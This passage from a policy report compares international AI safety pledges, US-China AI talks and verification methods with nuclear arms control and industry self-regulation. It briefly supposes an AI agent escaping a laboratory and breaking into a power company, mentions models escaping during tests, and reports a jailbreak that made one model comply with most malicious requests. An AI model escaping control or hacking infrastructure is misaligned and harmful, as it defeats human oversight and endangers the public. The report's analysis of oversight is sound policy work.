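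The governments' clearest individual promise is to offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, so that people with reasonable grounds for concern about systemic risks can report them without fear of legal or professional retaliation. Such a channel might have helped the OpenAI staff whose security warnings executives reportedly set aside before the Hugging Face attack. An OpenAI employee in San Francisco could report to the French or Canadian government, but neither could do much if the company then dismissed them under American law.

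### Common methods and common limits

Stanciuc reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks the declaration lacks enforcement power, and also points out that it sets no shared risk limits. The signatories could therefore build the common framework, test two models in the same way and still let each company decide how much danger is acceptable. Cohere might stop at a result that OpenAI considers tolerable, or the reverse.

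A defender could reply that governments need a common method before they can set common limits. Joint testing supports this view, since three national institutes got quite different scores from the same model on a reading test. With a shared limit, those scores could have led to a dispute about the test instead of a decision about the model. Governments that set a limit too early might also choose one that is easy to measure but has little to do with the danger.

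This is a good argument for waiting to set a limit on a test score, but many useful limits don't depend on a score. The signatories could have agreed not to test hacking ability in an environment with an unmonitored route to the internet, and not to release a model before completing the tests in the developer's own safety framework. An outsider with access to company records could check compliance with either rule today.

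In May 2024, ministers in Seoul set a goal of developing shared risk thresholds by February 2025. The Paris Call came 21 months after that deadline and does not mention thresholds. A plan to agree on methods first would be more convincing if it included a date for discussing limits.

### Who would carry it out

The declaration names no secretariat, sets no deadline and gives nobody the authority to decide whether a signatory has broken a promise. Technomedia asks who could force a developer to postpone a release if an independent test found a danger. Under the Paris Call, only a national authority that already had that power could do so.

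Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version both list "verification" among the areas that need immediate results, but the Canadian version omits it. The Canadian page appears to have gone online about an hour before the French one, so it may reproduce an earlier draft. The difference has little practical effect, because no version provides a procedure for verification.

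Time is also a problem. Anthropic had just released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 when the signatories met. If they take a year to agree on a reporting format, the models they had in mind will be several generations old.

The signatories could easily fix some of this by asking the International Network to run the repository. The US belongs to the Network, so American officials could help develop the tests without signing the declaration. But they might also resist any attempt to turn the Network from a group of scientists into a body that judges companies.

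Outsiders can still check a few things without a secretariat, including whether a public repository exists and whether each country that signed has a whistleblower channel. Anyone could likewise check the Seoul commitments by looking for a company's framework on its website. Those commitments also had a deadline, yet many signatories did not publish a framework. The Paris Call has no deadline, so a signatory that has done nothing can always say it is still working on it.

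### The G20 and Dumfries House

Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026). Britain will chair the group of large economies that year, so its ministers can put the subject on the agenda. At the end of November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for global cooperation and warned that AI was reaching a "tipping point" at which systems might escape human control.

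The biggest gap in the Paris Call is that neither the United States nor China accepted it. The G20 could fill that gap because both are members. Only four of its 19 member countries (Canada, France, Japan and the UK) are on the Dutch list. But the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. A text that both the United States and China accept would probably be weaker than the Paris Call. Britain would do better to seek agreement on something narrow, such as a common form for reporting incidents, than on a complete framework, because governments with very different views on regulation may still want to know when a model has broken into a power company.

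In early December, several developers also agreed to the ten Dumfries House Principles, drafted by the Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit. Negotiations had begun two months earlier, after King Charles III invited participants to a meeting at Dumfries House in Scotland. LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories.

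The principles are broader than the Paris Call, covering the environment, fairness and human dignity as well as safety. Developers promise models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and remain under human control. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. The honesty pledge is also difficult to test because it does not specify how often a model may deceive its users or who should measure this.

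Google's signature on the Dumfries House text is still interesting because the company did not sign the Paris Call. It is evidently willing to join its main rivals in a public promise made in Britain. But the Dumfries House text requires much less than the Paris Call, and Google could sign it without publishing any test results in a format that anyone else uses.

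## China and voluntary restraint between rival states

China's leading developers did not join the Paris Call, but they have made safety promises at home. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), agreeing to set up risk management teams, test their models rigorously, protect data and infrastructure, be more open and support safety research. The alliance is part of a think tank under China's industry ministry. The signatories include Alibaba and DeepSeek, neither of which signed the Seoul commitments.

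Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted "distinctive similarities" between the Chinese and Seoul commitments. But the Chinese text has no equivalent of the Seoul promise to set risk thresholds and withhold a model that exceeds them. A company could therefore keep every Chinese commitment and still release a model that its own tests had shown to be dangerous.

Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign in Seoul, although the drafters had approached others. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* drew attention to the Chinese participation when it announced the pledge not to deploy models with unmanageable risks. MLex (2025) reported that more Chinese companies, including MiniMax, had joined by the following February. 01.AI also signed. But Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not published frameworks when SaferAI did its study.

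### What China tests, and who checks

The closest Chinese counterpart to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy on AI safety. It sorts models into three zones. A model in the green zone needs only routine precautions, and one that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. If a model crosses a "red line", the framework calls for suspending its development or deployment.

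The laboratory applied this scheme to Chinese and Western models. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, and the laboratory could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. Those models are now several generations old, but the published results show that Chinese researchers can release assessments like this, including unwelcome findings. The assessment does not bind the companies whose models the laboratory tested.

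China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which brings together existing universities and institutes. At first it did more to represent China abroad than to test AI systems. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its creation a "pivotal moment", while AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* asks whether it is "mostly talk".

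Chinese law has more force than any of these arrangements. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) describes several layers of governance, from national regulations to voluntary standards. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can refuse, a power over release that American officials lack.

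But the assessment is mainly about content. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks, mostly concerning political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and personal rights. The company tests its model on at least 300 questions from a bank of questions the model should refuse. The model must refuse at least 95% of them, so it can answer 15 of 300 and still pass. That threshold may be tolerable for insults, but it would be a poor standard for instructions on making a virus more contagious.

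The company or an evaluator it hires carries out the assessment. The authorities review it and may test the service themselves. They publish the names of registered services but not the test results, so a foreign government learns only that a model passed. The rules also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so the law is weakest before release, as in the EU.

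### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls that meeting "a mismatch", because the American delegation consisted of technical experts and the Chinese one included political and foreign policy officials. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel did not continue after the US administration changed.

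In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to resume talks on AI, after a gap that Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found remarkable given the pace of the technology. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported that the first session took place in September as part of the trade negotiations. Expectations had been low, and one consultant quoted in Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* thought the two sides might try to agree on what a frontier model is. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reported that the Americans proposed a system for the two countries to warn each other of AI incidents and kept chip export controls out of the discussion.

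The leaders accepted that proposal at their Washington summit days later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements in which the two governments promise a regular dialogue and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The White House said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement still refers to AI.

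A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an agent escaped from a Chinese laboratory and broke into an American power company, the company might mistake the breach for a state attack, and a quick call from Beijing could correct that. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would answer the call or what would happen next. It is also unclear how serious an incident must be before a government has to report it.

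On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the two countries' leaders met in Shenzhen nine days later, he instead announced that they had agreed no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

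*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. The official Chinese account, reproduced in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's call to keep AI under human control but no military agreement. That week the US further restricted China's access to advanced chips, and Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead. Any exchange on testing will be between governments that are trying to slow each other down.

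China says it wants a wider forum for governing AI. In Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026), a foreign ministry spokesperson called the UN the "main channel". 界面's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026) reports that the ministry objected to closed and exclusive circles in November, after the US and nine other countries signed an AI declaration. At the Security Council in September, the US had rejected international controls while China called for shared governance, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026).

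This position suits China, which would have more influence at the UN than in a group led by Washington. Beijing risks little by holding it as long as the US refuses, so it is weak evidence that China would accept foreign inspectors, but it does give other governments a reason to ask. A narrow request would be the most useful test, and some Chinese experts favour a narrow approach. A Tsinghua scholar cited by Concordia AI calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic" and suggests technical exchanges on evaluation and joint exercises instead.

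### Open-weight models and the limits of coverage

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba. Anyone can download and retrain these models, which is a problem for a framework that covers only some developers, even if those developers keep every promise.

Suppose two companies withhold a model because it can help a novice make a biological weapon. Six months later, a third company outside the framework publishes the weights of a model with the same ability. The restraint has delayed public access to that ability by six months. For a software flaw, that may be enough time to repair most vulnerable systems. Societies cannot develop and distribute vaccines against every plausible virus in six months, so the delay may be much less useful for biology.

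Open weights also let users remove safeguards outside the model. In its paper on R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek rated the model's own safety as moderate and said that its filtering system improved safety. A person who downloads the weights can leave out the filter. They also need no account, so no provider can monitor their requests, cut off their access or report an incident. Someone who retrains the model is also a developer in a sense and may never have heard of the framework.

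A dangerous open-weight model can also weaken the signatories' own standards, because several company frameworks take rivals' releases into account.

However, open weights make a model easier for a rival state to check once it is released. The US government needs no permission to test a Chinese model that it can download. In September 2025, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. Beijing cannot examine a closed American model in the same way. Open-weight models are also the hardest to control, so an agreement that excluded them would leave out a large part of the danger as well as the models that rivals can most easily check.

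### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

Rival states have restrained themselves without a treaty before. In August 1958, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American nuclear tests for a year once test-ban negotiations began that October. Britain made a similar offer. The Soviet Union tested twice more after the talks opened and then stopped as well. Each government made its own declaration, and none accepted inspections.

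Both sides could detect many nuclear tests without inspectors. An explosion in the atmosphere spreads radioactive debris that aircraft can collect thousands of miles away, and large underground blasts produce seismic waves. Scientists from both blocs had met in Geneva that summer and concluded that a network of about 170 land stations and ten ships could detect explosions down to about five kilotons. Nobody built the network, but each side was confident that it would notice if the other resumed large tests.

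New American data soon showed that small underground tests were harder to tell apart from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that setting off a bomb in a huge cavity could weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300, so a 30-kiloton explosion might look like one of 0.1 kilotons. The parties had also not settled what counted as a test. During the moratorium, the American laboratory at Los Alamos secretly carried out 35 experiments in which bomb material released a tiny amount of nuclear energy, and disclosed them only in 1987.

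The moratorium lasted almost 34 months. At the end of 1959, Eisenhower declared the US free to resume testing, although he promised to give notice. France, which was not part of the moratorium, tested its first bomb in February 1960, and the Soviet Union later cited French tests as one of its reasons for resuming. On 1 September 1961, the Soviet Union began a series of more than 50 tests in about two months, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. It must have started preparing for them during the moratorium. The US detected the first test at once and resumed its own two weeks later.

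The moratorium was real restraint, since all three powers wanted to test new designs, and it helped lead to the 1963 treaty that banned tests everywhere except underground. Good detection ensured that the US knew about the breach immediately and did not remain the only side holding back, but it did not prevent the breach.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991–1992

On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the US would destroy all its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons, more than 2,000 warheads, and remove short-range nuclear weapons from its surface ships and attack submarines. Mikhail Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin confirmed and extended them for Russia in January 1992. The US and the Soviet Union had just spent nine years negotiating a formal treaty on long-range weapons.

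These promises were much harder to check than a halt to testing. A warhead is small enough to move by lorry, and satellite images cannot show whether a bunker contains ten or a hundred. Western estimates of the Soviet stock ranged from about 12,000 weapons to more than 20,000, so US officials could not work out how many should remain after the cuts. They later gained some view of the process through American funding for secure storage and transport, but gained no right to watch Russia dismantle these warheads.

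The US removed the weapons from its ships by mid-1992 and dismantled the last of the ground-launched warheads in 2003. Russia brought the weapons in other former Soviet republics back to its own territory by May 1992, a large and visible achievement, but its later record is disputed. In 2004, an American official said that Russia had not kept most of its promises on ground forces, and Russia replied that the promises had been gestures of goodwill rather than obligations. Neither side formally ended the arrangement, but Congress has since funded a new nuclear cruise missile for submarines, which would reverse part of the American cut.

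Both governments had strong reasons to act alone. Many of the American weapons had such a short range that they would have exploded in Germany, and the Soviet Union was breaking up with nuclear weapons scattered across its republics. The American cuts were therefore fairly shallow by the standard of depth that Downs and colleagues proposed, however many warheads they removed. The case is evidence that rivals can act fast on a danger they both want to reduce, but it provides little evidence about whether either would give up something it valued.

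### What carries over to AI

Rival states can detect an explosion from thousands of miles away, but not a skipped evaluation, which leaves no evidence. A developer that never ran its biology tests can release the same model and make the same public statement as one that spent three months on them. Even if a rival knew that the tests were run, it could not tell from outside whether the testers had tried hard. In the two-developer example, a lower chance of detection meant that a developer kept its promise only if it cared much more about the future. On that reasoning, a moratorium on AI releases would be easier to sustain than a promise to evaluate, because a public release is visible, and a pause in training would be somewhere in between.

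The 1991 cuts are the closer comparison, since their results were also largely hidden. They suggest choosing promises that each government would mostly want to keep anyway. Washington and Beijing both have an interest in keeping biological weapons from terrorists and preventing models from escaping during tests. Each could announce that its developers must test for these dangers and invite the other to do the same. If one cheated, the other would not lose much, because its tests would still protect its public from its own models.

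Goodwill is a poor substitute for verification when rival states promise to hold back more capable models. A government that kept such a promise while its rival secretly broke it would risk falling behind in hacking and military technology. Model weights are also easier to hide than warheads, because they can be copied onto a few disks without moving the original.

### Verification methods and how ready they are

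At the Security Council, Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for systems that would let states assess frontier models and verify each other's commitments, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Researchers have begun to work out what such systems would involve. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on 18 expert interviews, proposes six layers of checks for projects that use thousands of advanced chips. One is inside the chips, two use monitoring devices attached to them, and three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. The layers are meant to be largely independent, so that a state would have to defeat several to cheat.

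Many of the technical layers do not exist yet. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, reach a similar conclusion but argue that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often make up for missing technology. The main options differ widely in how soon states could use them:

| Method | What it could show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
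| Satellite images and other intelligence | Where large data centres are, and roughly how much power they use | Available now, but cannot identify the model |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Hidden projects or skipped tests | Available now, but weaker where staff fear their government |
| Data-centre inspections | Whether chips and records match what a state declared | Feasible now if the state admits inspectors |
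| Monitoring devices attached to chips | Whether the chips' activity fits the declared work | Needs development and testing against deception |
| Security features inside chips | Tamper-resistant records of what the chips ran | Some parts exist, but not proven against a state that owns the chips |

Most of these methods are better at detecting a secret training run than a skipped evaluation. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks, whereas many evaluations need only a small fraction of that computing power. So a state could watch every large data centre in a rival country and still not know whether anyone had tested the models.

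One option is to require developers to have a certificate showing that a test took place, because a missing certificate would be easier to notice than a missing test. The developer would first compute a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Testers whom both states trust would then run agreed evaluations on that exact file and sign a certificate of the result. At release, inspectors would check that the model on the company's servers had the same fingerprint.

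The individual steps use familiar techniques, but the scheme has gaps. The fingerprint does not cover the tools and instructions that a company adds around the model, which can alter the model's capabilities. It also does not cover undeclared models that the company uses only internally, so states would still need to monitor chips or inspect data centres. The two governments would have to agree on the tests, but the American benchmarks for hacking are classified.

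No developer has yet reached the level of auditing that Brundage and colleagues designed to support a treaty. Physical inspections could start sooner, but they would require the United States and China to let each other's experts into buildings that hold some of their most valuable commercial and military secrets. So far, the two governments have publicly agreed only to talk and to warn each other.

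## Self-regulation in nuclear power and chemicals

The nuclear power and chemical industries each began regulating themselves while trying to recover from a disaster that had turned the public against all their companies, but only nuclear power has a convincing record of policing itself. American nuclear power companies have sent engineers to inspect each other's plants since the early 1980s, although no law requires them to. Chemical companies made their own safety promises in the late 1980s, but for more than ten years no outsider had to check whether they kept them.

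### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, alongside stricter government rules. That December, the companies that ran nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

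They did so largely because they feared that an accident at the worst-run plant could ruin companies that ran their own plants well. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study based on well over 100 interviews, takes its title from this predicament.

*Changing Business as Usual* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, describes how INPO works and considers INPO as a model for offshore drilling. At that time, 26 companies ran 104 reactors at 66 sites, and INPO inspected each site every two years. An inspection team has about 20 people. A third are permanent inspectors, a third are on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest come from other companies for that one inspection. They spend two weeks studying the plant's data, then two weeks on site, where they watch staff at work and test them in simulated emergencies.

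INPO had about 400 employees and a budget of $99 million in 2010, or $1.5 million per site. It matches the industry's salaries, so it can hire people who know as much as those they inspect, which government agencies often can't do.

INPO grades each site from 1 (best) to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them every site's grade. Executives whose plants have a 4 must explain it on the spot. At a larger dinner, INPO congratulates the plants with a 1, an honour that one former executive compared to an Academy Award. About 40% of sites get a 1, and 10–15% get a 3 or 4.

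The grades also affect insurance premiums, because the industry's mutual insurer sees them and charges well-run plants less. No company had ever left INPO, and one that did would have to show the insurer how it would obtain equivalent oversight and would risk losing its cover.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can shut them down, backs up INPO and the insurer. INPO meets the NRC four times a year and tells it about serious problems at particular plants, but otherwise keeps its assessments private. A chief executive who is willing to bear embarrassment and pay a higher premium can still lose the right to run the plant. In the example of two developers, cooperation failed because skipping an assessment carried little penalty and was hard to detect. INPO's inspections make neglect easier to detect, and the insurer and the NRC penalize it.

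### Warnings at Peach Bottom

INPO made its reputation with the case of Peach Bottom, a Pennsylvania plant where Philadelphia Electric ran two working reactors. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out much of the history in a letter to a committee of Philadelphia Electric's board. Austin (1988), the company's president, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 1984 | INPO finds that performance is declining and tells the company's top executives |
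| December 1985 | INPO gives the plant a 5, the lowest grade |
| October 1986 | INPO finds some improvement and raises the grade to 4 |
| 31 March 1987 | The NRC orders the plant to shut down |
| September 1987 | INPO lowers the grade to 5 again |
| 11 January 1988 | Pate writes to the board committee |
| 3 February 1988 | The company's president resigns |
| April 1989 | The NRC allows the plant to restart |

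The oil spill commission treats the case as a victory for INPO and credits INPO's concerns with prompting the shutdown. In testimony from February 1988, released in the same file as Gutierrez's memo *Allegation of NRC Inspector Sleeping in Peach Bottom Control Room* (1987), the NRC gave a different reason: it had confirmed reports that operators were sleeping on duty and that their supervisors knew. It had already fined the company several times, including $200,000 in 1986. Pate's own chronology also attributes the shutdown order to the reports of sleeping.

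The evidence suggests that INPO's pressure was not enough by itself. Its inspectors identified bad management more than two years before the shutdown and told the right people. Pate also met the company's two top executives privately in April 1986, after operators had mishandled the reactor's control rods. The company drew up improvement plans, but the problems continued. Even the lowest grade, a 5, didn't close the plant, although the oil spill commission reports that a 5 now triggers a shutdown.

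INPO had more influence once the reactors were off. The company tried to blame the operators, but INPO and a panel of executives from other companies insisted that corporate management was at fault. Pate told the board committee in August 1987 that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC but was unlikely to produce lasting improvements. When the company refused to let INPO see records of its internal investigation, he insisted until it gave way. In those records, witnesses described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

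TMIA (2019), a group that campaigns on nuclear safety in Pennsylvania, links the president's resignation to INPO's report, which called the plant an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. The president resigned 23 days after Pate's letter. INPO had no legal powers and still helped to remove the president of a large company, but the company needed the NRC's permission to reopen its plant at the time.

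Losing the use of the reactors penalized the company far more than the NRC's fine did. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the cost of the shutdown to the company at about $250 million, mostly for replacement electricity and changes to the plant. The fine was $1.25 million, although it was the largest in the NRC's history.

Under the White House accord, an auditor reports its findings to a committee of the developer's board. No licensing agency enforces those findings, so a developer that ignores them does not risk losing a license.

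### How much credit INPO deserves

American plants have become much safer since INPO began its inspections. The oil spill commission reports fewer automatic emergency shutdowns and a sixfold fall in a measure of radiation accidents since the 1980s. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, quotes the NRC's chair, Ho Nieh, as saying that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". The NRC has less reason than INPO to exaggerate how intrusive that process is.

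It is much harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every American company with a nuclear plant belongs to it, so there are no non-members for comparison. The government also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and companies had a financial reason to improve. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. Some of INPO's recommendations therefore pay for themselves.

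The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has at times criticised INPO for inspecting some plants with too little scepticism, and has questioned whether an organisation funded by the industry can be impartial. This is the same conflict of interest as in the Gujarat factories, but INPO is less exposed to it. A company can't replace INPO with a more lenient inspector, and the other companies that fund it would suffer if it overlooked a dangerous plant. They have less reason to object if INPO is too harsh on another company.

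Secrecy is a more serious objection. Managers probably speak more openly to inspectors who won't publish what they hear, but people living near a plant can't find out its grade and have to trust the insurer and the NRC to act on it.

### The World Association of Nuclear Operators

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, damaged support for nuclear power in countries that used quite different reactors and had no influence over Soviet safety. Nuclear companies in those countries faced the same problem that American companies had faced after Three Mile Island. In May 1989, operators from both sides of the Cold War met in Moscow and founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo and a coordinating office in London.

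WANO began with exchange visits between plants in the East and West, and added peer reviews in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. In a peer review, experienced staff from other operators spend two or three weeks at a plant, watch how people work, and give the operator a confidential report on what they would improve. Confidentiality made it easier for a company to admit foreigners, because their findings would not appear in a newspaper or a diplomatic dispute.

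The earlier exchange visits are an encouraging precedent for the United States and China. Engineers from rival blocs went into each other's plants without a treaty because each side wanted the other's reactors to be safe. But Soviet operators were not competing with Western ones for customers, and a civilian power station holds far fewer military secrets than a data centre that trains frontier models. The visitors also came to share experience with the plant's staff, not to check whether a government was cheating.

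WANO's sanctions are weaker than INPO's. Its members answer to dozens of national regulators, some much less independent than the NRC, and buy insurance in different markets. Other operators can press a company to improve, and in principle WANO can expel it. But expulsion would leave the plant running and deprive its staff of WANO's advice, so it is a poor threat against the operators that most need help.

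The accident at Fukushima in March 2011 exposed another weakness in WANO's reviews, which concentrated on how staff operated a plant and largely took its design for granted. Tokyo Electric Power, which ran the plant, was a member of WANO. The disaster began when a tsunami rose far above the height the plant's designers had allowed for, and even a good review of the operators would not have revealed that the site was too low.

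WANO's members agreed that October to review each plant every four years instead of about every six, with a follow-up visit in between, and to review every new reactor before it started up. The reviews began to cover emergency plans, severe accidents and the storage of used fuel, and later some aspects of design. WANO also began to grade plants and to examine companies' headquarters, where the trouble at Peach Bottom had started. Members accepted these substantial changes without a treaty, but only after a second catastrophe, 22 years after WANO's founding.

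The audits under the White House accord have a similar gap, since they take the design of a developer's controls for granted.

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Chemical companies launched Responsible Care in Canada the following year, and the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, adopted it in October 1989. The companies felt they had to act together because the industry's reputation was falling and most people didn't distinguish one company from another. In polls, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

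The American association made the programme a condition of membership. The programme had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices covering matters such as pollution, accidents and transport. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), point out that the codes required activities but no particular results. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases", but could choose which wastes to reduce and by how much, so it could have met the requirement by using less paper in its offices.

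Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

The programme later spread to more than 50 countries. Its requirements vary a good deal, according to *Voluntary Codes*, and in many countries a company can belong to the national chemical association without taking part.

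### Who joined, and whether they improved

King and Lenox could test the American programme because a federal law requires factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals. They used reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies. Only 130 of the companies were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

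King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because a pound of arsenic does more harm than a pound of methanol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that estimate. This kept a large, well-run plant from scoring worse than a small, careless one.

They found that companies that were dirtier than others in their branch of the industry were more likely to be members, as were larger companies, better-known companies, and those in dirtier branches.

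Members then improved more slowly than non-members. The yearly difference was small, at 0.045 points on a scale where companies' scores had a standard deviation of 0.8, but it added up over the six years. Another test compared total releases before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members' yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points, while members' rose by less than 2. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted releases by nearly half over the decade, so a member could truthfully advertise large reductions even though there was no sign that the programme had contributed to them.

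The finding that members did worse is less certain than the finding that they did no better. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own earlier record, the effect of membership was still negative but no longer statistically significant. They describe the evidence for slower improvement as weak. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left during the period, so it could easily miss a real effect. Members may also have reported their releases more carefully, which would have made them look dirtier.

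### Why poor performers join

Economists call the first of these problems adverse selection. A voluntary programme attracts the participants that gain most from its label rather than those that most deserve it. Suppose the label is worth 5 to any company that carries it, because regulators and neighbours trust that company more. Meeting the standard costs a clean company 2 and a dirty one 8. If an outsider checks compliance, the clean company would gain 3 by joining and the dirty one would lose 3, so only the clean company joins and the label is accurate.

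If nobody checks, the dirty company can join on paper for a cost of 1, spent on forms and meetings, and gain 4. It then profits more from the programme than the honest member does. As the public learns that dirty companies also carry the label, the label's value falls. Once the value is below 2, an honest company has no reason to pay for the real work, but a paper member still profits until the value drops below 1.

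An honest company could save money sooner by also joining only on paper. This is moral hazard, in which a member reduces its effort because nobody can observe it. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) treats both problems, along with free riding by companies that stay out, as the main obstacles to self-regulation.

Responsible Care did not go through this whole sequence. King and Lenox found no sign that, after 1990, clean companies were leaving or dirty ones were rushing to join. Attracting poor performers is also not in itself a fault in a safety programme, since they have the most to improve. Responsible Care failed because it admitted poor performers without making them better.

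### Pollution and accidents

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, reached a harsher conclusion than King and Lenox. They followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and found that membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of that decline.

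Their main improvement was to account for companies choosing whether to join. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, explains the method with the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme becomes cheaper for the whole company, but that pressure doesn't directly change what a Dow plant in Louisiana releases. Such differences in local pressure let the researchers separate the effect of membership from the reasons for joining.

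The method fails if Dow applies what it learned in New Jersey to its other plants. But the resulting error would make membership look better than it was, so it can't easily explain a rise in pollution.

Membership had the opposite effect on accidents. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran counted accidents serious enough to kill at least one person or put three in hospital. Their main estimate is that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. The size of the effect is therefore very uncertain, but both estimates show a reduction, and even the smaller one implies savings of $180 million a year.

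The two results are compatible because accidents and routine pollution harm different people. An explosion destroys the company's own equipment, injures its staff and attracts news coverage. Chemical accidents in the United States cause losses of $3–5 billion a year. A company that learns at an industry meeting how to prevent one has good reason to use the advice. Neighbours suffer most of the harm from legal, everyday releases, and few of them can tell which plant is responsible. In the two-developer example, an assessment needs no enforcement if it is worth more to the developer than it costs, and the same seems true of much accident prevention.

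If AI developers behave similarly, voluntary frameworks should work best against dangers that would visibly hurt the developer, such as the theft of its model weights or an agent that breaks into another company's systems. They should work worst against harms that are spread over many people and hard to trace to one model, such as manipulation or a gradual rise in fraud.

### Outside certification

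The industry changed the programme shortly after King and Lenox published their results. According to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), the industry replied that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new mandatory security programme included third-party verification. American members also had to get outside auditors to certify their management systems. Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* cites a federal report that credited King and Lenox's research with a direct role in the reform.

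The studies of pollution and accidents both end in 2001, so they can't show whether certification helped. Certification should at least have made it harder for a company to join and do nothing. But the auditors certify that a company has a proper system for managing its risks, not that it pollutes less, so a company could still pass with modest targets it had set for itself.

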